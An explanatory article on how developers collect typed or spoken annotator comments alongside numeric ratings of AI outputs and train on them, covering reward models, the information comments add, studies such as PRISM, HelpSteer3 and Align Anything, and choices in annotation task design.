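# Collecting spoken and typed comments alongside numeric ratings of AI outputs, and training on them

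## How ratings train a model, and where comments enter

Companies and research groups that build AI models pay people to judge the models' outputs, usually by giving a score, such as four out of five, or by choosing one answer over another. Developers then train the model to produce the kind of answer that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The same people can also explain their judgements by typing or speaking, and developers can train on those explanations too. This mixed feedback is multimodal because it arrives as numbers, text or voice, though the model itself may handle only text.

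Suppose an office notice moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, and a model writes two summaries of the notice. Summary A is curt and correct. Summary B is warm but gives the day as Tuesday. An annotator (a person asked or paid to judge model outputs) rates A 4 out of 5 and B 2 out of 5, and adds a comment about B: "Wrong day, it moved to Thursday. Nicer tone than A, keep that."

| Term | Meaning | In the meeting example |
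|---|---|---|
| Rating | Any numeric or forced-choice judgement | 4 for A and 2 for B, or simply "A over B" |
| Comment | Free-form feedback in the annotator's own words, typed or spoken | The remark about B |
| Justification | A comment that says why one answer is better than another | "A, because B has the wrong day" |
| Critique | A comment on the strengths and faults of a single answer | The remark about B, for the most part |
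| Refinement | An answer rewritten to do what a comment asks | B's friendly wording, with Thursday in place of Tuesday |

People mix these categories when they write. The remark about B is mainly a critique, but "nicer tone than A" is a comparison and "keep that" is an instruction to whoever rewrites the summary. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that language can both express a preference and suggest a specific change, as the annotator's remark does. The field's vocabulary is not settled either. The survey uses "critique" for any direct judgement of one piece of behaviour, often just good or bad, so a thumbs-down would count as a critique there but is a rating in the table.

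### From ratings to a trained model

Two OpenAI papers set out the version of RLHF that later work on language models builds on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied nearly the same method to a general assistant, InstructGPT.

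Both projects start from a language model that can already continue a text, and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific dataset) on examples of the task done well. In the Reddit work, the examples were summaries that users wrote of their own posts. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the thing being trained, here a probability distribution over the answers a model might give to a prompt.

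Next, the developers sample several answers to the same prompt and show them to annotators. Stiennon and colleagues showed two summaries at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at once, which saves effort because a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise choices and a ranking of nine contains 36.

A person could in principle reward the policy directly. Hardly anyone works this way because, as Kaufmann and colleagues explain, training would have to wait for the person at every step, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. Developers instead train a second model, called a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that produces one number instead of text. Once the developers have fitted it to the annotators' ratings,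 it can score the many answers that policy training requires, including those no person has seen. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, while their policy training used a million generated summaries.

In the last step the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (Both papers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO.) Without some restraint the policy would drift toward text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score. For a prompt x and an answer y, the full reward was

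R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the current policy gives the answer, π₀ is the probability the starting policy gave it, and β sets how much the penalty weighs. In their main runs β was 0.05. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely as it was at the start then loses 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points. That is a mild brake on an answer the reward model scores a full point higher than its rivals, and a decisive one where the gain is only a tenth of a point. The developers can then sample from the improved policy, collect new ratings and go round again.

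The method worked well enough to become standard. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the ratings it relies on are noisy. The annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another on about 73% of choices. The researchers on the summarization project also agreed with one another 73% of the time, even though they had designed the task themselves.

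### Two ways to fit the reward model

The simpler way is regression. Annotators score each answer on its own, and the developers train the reward model to predict the score, penalizing it by the square of its error. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as one of the two popular approaches, and says the target is usually a score on a five-point scale. In the meeting example, the targets are 4 for A and 2 for B. If a half-trained reward model predicts 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B, it misses each target by half a point, and the mean squared error is 0.25.

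The other way uses only the choice between two answers. It rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends on the difference between their scores and on nothing else:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Put differently, the score difference is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks A. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the choice the annotator really made:

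loss = −ln P(preferred answer over the other)

The same half-trained scores, 3.5 and 2.5, differ by 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, as the probability that the annotator prefers A. The annotator did prefer A, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the reward model had swapped the two scores, it would have given the annotator's choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss would have been 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters a little at a time to reduce the average loss over many thousands of pairs. The loss on this pair falls only if the gap widens in A's favour.

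Adding ten points to both scores, so that A has 13.5 and B has 12.5, leaves the Bradley–Terry loss at 0.31 because the difference is still 1, but raises the mean squared error from 0.25 to about 100. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has meaning only relative to another score, and both OpenAI teams shifted theirs afterwards so that human-written answers averaged zero. The mean squared error for this pair reaches zero once the model outputs 4 and 2, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss at that gap is still 0.13 and keeps shrinking as the gap grows.

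The choice between scores and comparisons depends partly on what people can judge reliably. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, comparisons are generally easier to give and are less affected by one annotator's 4 being another's 3, but each one carries little information. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and keeps the scores separately. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues worked out the choices from scores alone, as one could here (4 beats 2, so A beats B), and found the resulting Bradley–Terry models lackluster.

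### Where the comments come in

Neither formula includes the remark about B. The Bradley–Terry loss on the meeting pair is 0.31 whether or not the annotator types an explanation.

This was true even where developers had asked for written comments. Stiennon and colleagues built a website where annotators could explain their decisions. Annotators also wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post, and recorded their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. The loss used only which summary the annotator preferred. The team still found the written interpretations useful, because they revealed ambiguities that an annotator might have missed after reading the post.

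Checkboxes can record some of what a comment would. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators score answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and fill in eleven yes-or-no labels, including whether an answer made things up and whether it respected the constraints in the prompt. A label for made-up facts would probably catch the wrong day in summary B. None of the eleven is about warmth, so the annotator's other point would go unrecorded, as would any other quality the form's designers did not anticipate.

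To use the comment itself, a developer has to alter the pipeline. One option is to have a person or another model rewrite B so that it says Thursday, then train the policy on the rewrite as an example of a good answer. The developer can also turn the comment into extra information for the reward model, such as a low mark for accuracy and a high one for tone, or train the policy on the comment's words without computing a score. Lambert thinks that written critiques are a richer signal than a choice but harder to collect, and that developers do not often use them extensively.

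The idea of teaching a machine by talking to it is older than InstructGPT. Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, review experiments in which people spoke to robots and game-playing programs. In one of these, by Tenorio and colleagues, certain words carried a fixed reward, so that "excellent" was worth +50 and "terrible" −50. Most of this work used the words and ignored the tone of voice. Other researchers treated language as advice about the next move. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) combined instructions such as "move left" with reinforcement learning, and *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) used advice in ordinary language to help train a program to play the arcade game Frogger. Work on text models increased around 2022 and 2023. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Madaan and colleagues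 that added written feedback to GPT-3's prompts. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) fine-tuned a model on summaries rewritten to follow human comments, and needed only about 100 comments. Open datasets with written reasons came later. Wang and colleagues believe their 2024 dataset is the first general-purpose one in which people wrote the reasons. However, there appears to be no published study in which annotators spoke their comments on a language model's answers, and researchers trained on the recordings or transcripts and compared the result with typed comments.

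A team that wants to train on comments first has to decide what to ask, whom to ask, and whether annotators comment before or after they rate. It then has to record the comments, typed or spoken, and keep each one linked to the right answer and rating, since "nicer tone than A" is useless if nobody knows which summary was A. Next, it has to check the comments. For example, if the annotator had given B a 2 and written only that the tone was lovely, someone would need to find out whether the rating or the comment was the mistake. The team then has to convert the comments that pass into something a training algorithm accepts, whether a rewritten answer, a set of scores or a text for the model to learn from. Finally, it should compare the result with a model trained on ratings alone at the same cost, because annotators could have used the time they spent commenting to rate more answers.

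## What a comment tells the trainer that a number does not

The annotator gave summary B a 2. A developer who sees only that number cannot tell whether B was wrong, too long, too chatty or badly punctuated. From the annotator's comment, "Wrong day, it moved to Thursday. Nicer tone than A, keep that", the developer learns what the error was, what the correct day is, and that B's tone was better than A's and should be kept.

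| What a comment can add | In the meeting example | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the rating | "Wrong day" | Mark B down for accuracy only |
| The place of the fault | The word "Tuesday" | Penalize that word and leave the rest of B alone |
| The remedy | "It moved to Thursday" | Correct B |
| Credit that the overall score hides | "Nicer tone than A, keep that" | Keep B's phrasing when correcting it |
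| Doubt or missing context | The annotator could have added: "Assuming there was no later notice" | Look for a later notice, or give the rating less weight |

The remark about tone matters because the rating alone can mislead the reward model. The model can learn to score A above B by favouring correct days, curt prose or both. If it favours curt prose, the policy will become less friendly, even though the annotator liked B's friendliness.

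The doubt in the last row is invented, because the real remark expresses none, but doubt is common. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and AI models built preference data together, reports that even trained annotators kept meeting pairs that were too ambiguous, subjective or dependent on context to choose between confidently. A forced choice looks the same whether the annotator was certain or guessing. A confidence scale, like the nine-point one Stiennon and colleagues used, would show how unsure the annotator was, but not why. If this annotator does not know whether a later notice exists, ten more annotators will not know either, so the developer would do better to find out than to buy more ratings.

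Annotators do not supply all of this by default. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators explained both their comparisons and their scores. When comparing two answers, they tended to write more and to name differences, such as the losing answer being "a bit unnatural". When scoring a correct answer by itself, they sometimes wrote little more than that it followed the instruction.

### How much a rating can carry

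A signal with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits of information. A choice between two answers therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a score on a seven-point scale at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. In practice both carry less, because a result the developer could have guessed is less informative than a surprising one. If the reward model already gives one of two summaries a 73% chance of being preferred, learning the annotator's choice provides 0.84 bits on average.

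*Feedback Descent* (2025), which describes a way to improve texts using comparisons with written feedback, argues that a preference alone leaves out why one answer is better and how to improve it. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) had raised a similar problem in robotics. It notes that a person has to watch two robot movements to provide at most one bit of information, and proposes showing one movement and asking for a comment instead.

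Developers can also get more information from ratings by asking raters to rank several answers at once. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine answers. Four answers can be ordered in 24 ways and nine in 362,880, so a ranking could carry up to 4.6 bits for four answers and up to 18.5 bits for nine. But even a full ranking of nine answers doesn't explain why the rater preferred one to another.

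How much a comment tells the trainer depends on what the trainer was unsure about beforehand, so the comment's size in bits can't show that it is worth more than a rating. The remark about B has 62 characters, which take up 496 bits in a plain text file, but nearly all of that is spelling, grammar and choice of words. "It says Tuesday but the meeting is on Thursday" has different characters and would teach a trainer the same thing about the date. A page of vague praise might teach it nothing.

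### Two explanations of one choice

Suppose a rater prefers summary A to summary B, and A is both more accurate and shorter. The preference alone doesn't show which difference mattered, and real pairs of answers differ in many more ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People use common sense to assume that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause of the choice.

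A small calculation shows what a comment can do about this. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes reward modelling as Bayesian inference, in which each possible reward function is a hypothesis and human feedback is evidence for or against it. Bayes' rule updates each hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the feedback under that hypothesis, then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

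Take just two hypotheses about the annotator, that they value accuracy or that they value brevity, and give each a probability of 0.5. Both predict that the annotator will choose A, let us say with probability 0.9. After the choice,

P(accuracy) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The rating has taught the trainer nothing about the annotator's reason. A thousand more ratings of the same pair would not help, since both hypotheses predict those equally well too. Now suppose that an annotator who values accuracy would write "wrong day" with probability 0.6, and one who values brevity with probability 0.1. After the comment,

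P(accuracy) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

The result depends on the comment being a good guide to what the annotator cares about. Perhaps people who prefer short summaries also tend to write "wrong day", because it sounds like a more respectable objection. If the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, the same comment raises accuracy only to 0.57. People do give sincere reasons that had little to do with their choice, so a developer cannot assume that comments are a good guide.

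The trainer began with one bit of uncertainty about the reason. The same comment, "Wrong day", removes 0.41 bits of that uncertainty in the first case and less than 0.02 bits in the second.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general theory in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner attempts a problem repeatedly and gets text feedback after each attempt, but never sees its score. The text is useful to the extent that it rules out hypotheses about which attempts would score well. They measure difficulty by, roughly, the longest run of attempts in which the feedback so far still leaves it uncertain how well the next attempt would score. This measure is infinite when the feedback is random text.

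One of their examples is a chain of five reasoning steps with ten candidates for each, which works like a combination lock. If a learner gets feedback only on whether the whole chain is correct, it may have to try on the order of 100,000 (10⁵) chains. If the feedback also identifies the first wrong step, the learner can fix the steps in order, which takes around 50 (10 × 5) attempts. If the feedback includes the correct version of that step, five attempts are enough, and with a full worked solution, the learner doesn't need to search. These four kinds of feedback correspond to the bare verdict, the place of the fault, the remedy and the rewritten summary in the meeting example.

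The position of the first error has only six possible values here (one of the five steps, or no error), so it carries at most 2.6 bits. That is less than a seven-point score can carry, yet it cuts the search by a factor of 2,000. The position is so useful because it refers to a part of the answer that the learner can change. It could even be given as a number, but for most answers words are the easiest way for a person to identify such a part.

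The guarantees depend on assumptions that annotators may not meet. The learner must be able to interpret the feedback, and the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that on average no false hypothesis fits it better than the true one. An annotator who writes "wrong day" while reacting to the output's length breaks the second assumption. The theory also concerns a model making attempts at one problem, so the factor of 2,000 is not a forecast for reward models.

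### Align Anything and agreement between annotators

Comments that make annotators' reasons clearer might also make annotators agree more often. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Align Anything* for answers in text, images, audio and video. Their dataset covers eight kinds of task. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 3 on several qualities, such as how closely it followed the prompt or how natural the motion in a video looked, and gave a rationale for the scores. They also provided what the paper calls language feedback, a single text that combined a critique of the aspects they chose with suggested improvements. AI models wrote some of the feedback, with GPT-4o helping on text and images and Gemini 1.5 Pro on audio and video.

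To measure agreement, the team drew 100 pairs of answers from each kind of task and had 10 annotators compare them.

| Task | Agreement without language feedback | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text and image to text | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text to image | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Text and image to text and image | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Text and video to text | 62.1% | 67.2% |
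| Text to video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Text and audio to text | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Text to audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

The seven tasks that involve images, audio or video gained six points on average. Text alone gained 0.9 points, less than the reported spread of 2.1 points around the six-point average. For an ordinary language model, this is weak evidence that comments raise agreement at all.

The gains elsewhere cannot be attributed to the comments alone either. Ji and colleagues do not describe randomly assigning annotators to the two conditions, and they do not make clear whether annotators in the second condition wrote feedback themselves or read someone else's. This matters because ten people who read the same critique before choosing will probably agree more often even when the critique is wrong. A better test would randomly assign annotators to write a reason before choosing, write one afterwards,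 or write nothing. There appears to be no such experiment from 2025 or 2026 on language-model answers. The closest recent result comes from early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which language-model annotators labelled pairs more accurately when they received a written statement of what the preference was about.

The training results in *Align Anything* have a similar weakness. Ji and colleagues trained a feedback model on the language feedback, had the original model revise its answers with the feedback model's advice, and treated each revision as preferred to the original answer. They then compared training on these synthetic pairs with training on the same number of ordinary preference pairs. On one set of questions about images, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.0 before training, 88.2 after training on ordinary pairs and 97.4 after training on synthetic ones. The paper's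 headline figure is an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary training, but such ratios are unreliable when some of the ordinary gains are as small as 0.02 points.

The two kinds of training data also contained different answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of the feedback with the effect of the new revisions. In a further experiment that helps separate the two, revised answers to questions about images beat the unrevised ones 57.8% of the time when the trained feedback model wrote the advice, but only 44.8% of the time when the original model wrote it. The feedback data therefore contributed something, but part of that contribution may have come from GPT-4o's knowledge rather than the annotators'.

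### Predicting a person's later ratings

A reason that accurately describes what someone cares about should help predict what they choose next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants wrote open feedback, typically about 25 words. The study covered 1,396 participants and 29,347 answers.

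Chen and colleagues used simple rules to find comments asking for shorter or longer answers. Across all participants, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others received about 5.6 more points. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a participant's requests for shorter answers in their other conversations reduced this difference by 0.8 points. The relationship held when only comments from earlier conversations were used. The comments therefore helped predict later ratings, but a participant who made one standard deviation more of these requests than average still rated longer answers higher.

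Comments improved prediction very little. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8% of held-out pairs in the right order. Adding each person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while switching to a more flexible model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Of the personal sources tested, which included demographics and the priorities people had set on sliders, comments were still the only one with a 95% interval for the improvement entirely above zero. Chen and colleagues did not correct the intervals for the number of sources they compared.

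These figures probably understate what the comments contain. An independent coder's reading of a sample showed that the rules had caught only about a fifth of the requests about length, and participants had a median of only six conversations each. A language model reading each comment in full would likely find more. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect a few sentences per person to greatly improve a reward model.

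Wojtowicz and colleagues got more encouraging results by letting people correct what a system inferred about their preferences. After each choice, the system displayed the preferences it would infer, and the participant could delete the wrong ones or change their strength. In the meeting example, it might have inferred that the annotator loves short summaries, and the annotator could have deleted that. The system then used the corrections as a starting estimate when it fitted the person's preferences. In two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these edits improved predictions of choices not used in the fitting. Because the participants edited prepared statements, the experiments do not show that free-form comments would have worked as well. Part of the improvement also came from the list of preferences itself, which a language model had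 drawn up before anyone gave feedback.

### What ratings can reveal on their own

The calculation about accuracy and brevity somewhat understated how informative ratings can be, because it used only one pair. Suppose the developer also shows the annotator a curt summary with the wrong day and a long one with the right day. An annotator who values accuracy picks the long one with probability 0.9, and one who values brevity picks it with probability 0.1. If the annotator picks the long one, the probability that they value accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, slightly higher than the comment raised it.

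*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) suggests choosing the kind of feedback that is expected to reveal most about the reward. The second comparison is expected to reveal 0.53 bits. Waiting to see whether the annotator mentions the day is expected to reveal only 0.21, even with the more favourable probabilities, because an annotator who values accuracy may well write about something else. The best choice also changes as the trainer learns. In a simulated task with a three-part reward, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became better later, for fine-tuning. The value of comments may change in a similar way, so that the first hundred "wrong day" remarks give a reward model more information than the next ten thousand.

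Developers can also look for the reasons behind ratings inside a model trained on them. Two teams did this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at a time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports features that rise with human preference and that GPT-4o labelled as ethical considerations or as structured, analytical content. *SparseRM* (2025) examines the ten features that best separated preferred from rejected answers in a truthfulness test, and links four of them to judging whether statements are correct. This approach requires no explanations from annotators, but the features describe what goes with preference across a whole dataset, so they cannot show why this annotator gave summary B a 2.

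Inferring reasons from ratings statistically also requires comparisons that vary in the right ways. In the second comparison, the developer already suspected that accuracy and brevity mattered and could build a pair to separate them, but a comment can raise an objection that nobody had thought to test, such as an invented room number. In ordinary data, the possible reasons are often correlated. Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual, so raters who favor facts can give much the same ratings as raters who favor length. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models relied on text format when the training pairs reflected conflicting preferences.

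Comments can miss things too. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* assumes that a person who could mention many things will probably mention the one that would help most. They may instead mention whatever is easiest to put into words. For example, they may write "wrong day" but not mention that a paragraph drags, because that is harder to explain. And although language can convey a lot in one evaluation, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that this information is hard to capture in a reward model because people use language imprecisely and differently across cultures. In at least one experiment, training on written justifications lowered a reward model's accuracy.

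In the PRISM data, answers with more lists and headings got higher ratings, and answers with more refusal language got lower ones. But the rules Chen and colleagues used detected comments on formatting from only 12% of participants and complaints about refusals from 3%. Even if the rules missed most such comments, a developer who kept the comments and discarded the ratings could easily overlook how much people favored lists and headings.

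## Designing the task: what to ask, when and of whom

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked participants at the end of each conversation what an ideal interaction would have looked like, what was good and bad, what was missing and what they would change. Participants rarely commented on formatting or refusals, but the question mentioned neither. Replies averaged only about seven words per part of the question.

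Participants also had no way to attach a comment to a particular answer. The 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored 68,371 answers, more than eight for every comment. If someone wrote "too preachy" after a long conversation, a developer training a reward model would need to know which answers they meant but would have to guess. This matters little to a researcher comparing people's views across countries.

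### One answer or a pair

Showing raters two answers together helps them notice the differences, but a comment like "nicer tone than A" doesn't help train a model that will see only B. Developers who want critiques that make sense alone have to ask for them separately.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked for comments on each answer separately and on the choice between two answers. Over 6,400 annotators judged more than 40,000 pairs of answers. They first flagged tasks to skip, such as those containing personal data or asking for medical advice. They then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and ticked boxes for twelve common faults. For each answer, they explained the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer. Finally, they chose the better answer, said how much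 better it was, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

The style rules required annotators to write complete sentences, avoid lists and vague statements, and never write "I think that". Each comment began with a fixed phrase that restated the rating. The remark about summary B would have failed as a critique because it has 12 words, refers to A and contains an incomplete sentence. An acceptable version might begin, "The response is slightly helpful. It has a friendly tone, but it says the meeting is on Tuesday, when the notice moved it to Thursday." That is 25 words, so the annotator would have to write another 25 about a very short summary to reach the minimum.

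Uniform comments are easier to search and process. But the 50-word minimum encourages raters to pad their comments, and the ban on "I think that" removes the most natural way to express doubt.

### Scores, sliders and forced choices

Kirk and colleagues used a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software hid the 1–100 score so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. A slider captures how much better one answer is than another, and developers can convert scores into a ranking but not the reverse. But the team acknowledges that sliders demand more thought and add noise to each person's ratings.

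*Peering Through Preferences* tested whether scores and comparisons produce the same preferences. Thirteen people scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared the same answers in pairs, with the option of calling them equal. For 500 pairs, the researchers combined three people's judgements in each format and checked whether the scores implied the same result as the comparisons. They repeated the test with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 42,000 pairs.

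| Result for the pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of pairs when people judged them and 58% when the model did. Most of these differences involve a tie, partly because two answers that both deserve about a 5 will tie on a seven-point scale even if an annotator could choose between them side by side. Reversals are less common, but among the pairs where people picked a winner in both formats, the winners differed about a third of the time.

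It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the format, because different people did the two tasks. The researchers found 62.7% agreement between one annotator's choices and the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie. Applying the same rule to the human figures in the table gives 63.1%, so scores agreed with comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons agreed with other people's. Combining three people on each side should have reduced noise and raised agreement, so the format probably has some effect, but a smaller one than "60% disagreement" suggests. GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, so differences between annotators cannot explain its results.

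The format also affects how good a trained model looks. The researchers trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A team should therefore choose its evaluation format before it sees any results.

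Asking annotators to score each answer and also choose between the answers takes little extra effort, and when the scores and the choice conflict, that is a good reason to read the comment. Wang and colleagues gave up most of this check by telling annotators to match the strength of their preference to the difference in helpfulness scores.

Developers also have to decide how to handle ties. HelpSteer3 annotators could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equal. If they thought two answers were tied, the guidelines told them to slightly prefer the shorter one, so a reward model trained on these choices may learn to score shorter answers higher because of that rule. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) used a neater method in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* to build SpeechPref, a dataset of 20,000 pairs of answers that annotators listened to instead of reading.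 Annotators always had to pick a side, but the weakest of the four preference strengths was "negligibly better", which the team counted as a tie when evaluating models.

Finer scales help only if developers use the extra detail in training. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that Anthropic's early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to a two-way choice to train the reward model.

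### Comment before or after the rating

In PRISM, people scored answers during the conversation and commented at the end, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines also put the scores before the explanations. With this order, annotators rate answers as they would if nobody had asked for a comment, so developers can combine these ratings with ordinary ones. But annotators may then use the comment to defend the rating. Someone who has given an answer a 2 may look only for faults and forget to mention its good tone.

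If annotators comment before they rate, they may read more closely and catch an error such as a wrong day in a summary. However, looking for reasons could push the rating toward whatever is easiest to explain. Suppose two summaries both have the right day, and the annotator likes the warm one more than the short one. Asked for a reason, they may struggle to say what is good about its tone, notice that the other is shorter, and choose that one instead. The comment and the rating would then agree, but both would misrepresent what the annotator liked.

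A team could measure this effect on its own task by running the randomized experiment that *Align Anything* lacked, with pairs like the one above. If 27% of annotators choose the short summary without commenting and commenting first raises this to 32%, the team would need about 1,300 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A simpler safeguard is to ask for the rating first, let annotators change it after commenting, and keep both versions. If many ratings change, writing reasons is affecting them.

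Stiennon and colleagues' annotators wrote down their interpretation of a summary before rating it. This gives some of the benefit of close reading without asking people to justify a choice they have not made yet.

### Open boxes, guided questions and marked passages

An empty box gives annotators freedom, but it can also leave them unsure what to do. Some of Cho and colleagues' annotators found the task too open-ended, so the team gave them a list of criteria to consult and told them it was not exhaustive.

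Guidance can influence what people write about. Wang and colleagues used a keyword search and found words about length or detail in 38.0% of justifications for coding tasks and 31.3% of those for general tasks. They think the difference arose because the guidelines told coding annotators to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments. It may also be because the coding answers were about a fifth longer.

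A length limit can also lead annotators to leave out reasons. HelpSteer3 limited justifications to one or two sentences, and they averaged 215 characters. Its predecessor had no such limit, and its justifications averaged 483. Words related to correctness appeared in 49.4% of the shorter justifications and 67.7% of the longer ones, and the other qualities showed similar gaps. Longer texts have more chances to contain any given word, so this doesn't prove that the extra sentences were useful. Still, an annotator who has room for only one reason will probably leave out the less important one, which in the meeting example was B's tone.

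PRISM also used guided questions. After each conversation, participants moved sliders to show how well their top-rated model had performed on qualities such as good writing, and then how important each quality had been to their choice. The two sets of answers were strongly correlated for every quality except safety. This may be because people choose models for what they do well, but people who have just praised a model's writing may also be inclined to give it as their reason for choosing the model. The answers about importance may therefore not provide much independent evidence about reasons.

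The safest order is to ask an open question before specific ones, so that annotators record their own reasons before they see those on a checklist.

Marked passages show where a fault is, which matters a great deal in Xu and colleagues' theory. But if B had left out the room number, for example, annotators would have had nothing to highlight, so the form needs a separate "something is missing" button. Highlighting also doesn't suit tone well, since tone usually belongs to the whole text.

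### Optional or required comments

Annotators who can skip the comment will probably write mostly when something annoys them. The developer then has many comments on bad answers and few on what makes an answer good. If every comment is compulsory, annotators may type filler to get to the next task. A compromise is to have the software require comments on a random sample of pairs, so that annotators cannot avoid the difficult ones, and accept "nothing to add" as a reply.

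Cho and colleagues asked for a brief explanation with every choice and used the explanations mainly for quality control. New annotators completed ten trial pairs that the researchers had also judged. To continue, they had to give valid explanations that matched their choices and agree with the researchers at a Cohen's kappa above 0.6 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Those who fell short received feedback and tried another ten. The researchers then checked a small sample of every 100 pairs.

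The team trained only on the choices, but the explanations made it easier to detect people who chose at random. Such a person will be right about half the time but will find it much harder to write a plausible reason for each choice. The explanations also helped the team see why one model beat another. In one set of comparisons, the better follow-up question accounted for 37% of the fine-tuned model's wins.

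### Letting a language model ask the questions

Unlike a fixed form, a language model can ask a follow-up question when a reply is vague. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people about which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 invented examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open questions. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences without help, and in the articles task some labelled existing examples instead. There were 388 participants, and each interview lasted five minutes.

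Participants then answered yes or no to new cases, such as whether a particular email address should be valid. GPT-4 predicted their answers from the interview or the paragraph, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to each person's actual answer. Interviews led to better predictions than paragraphs in six of ten settings, or seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat paragraphs on all three subjects, though the study was too small to confirm this for the stolen bread. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

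Interviews can help partly because people don't anticipate every case. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The study asked people about their general preferences, not about an answer in front of them, so the gains may not carry over to commenting on AI outputs. But when an annotator writes only "not great", a model could use the same technique and ask what they would change.

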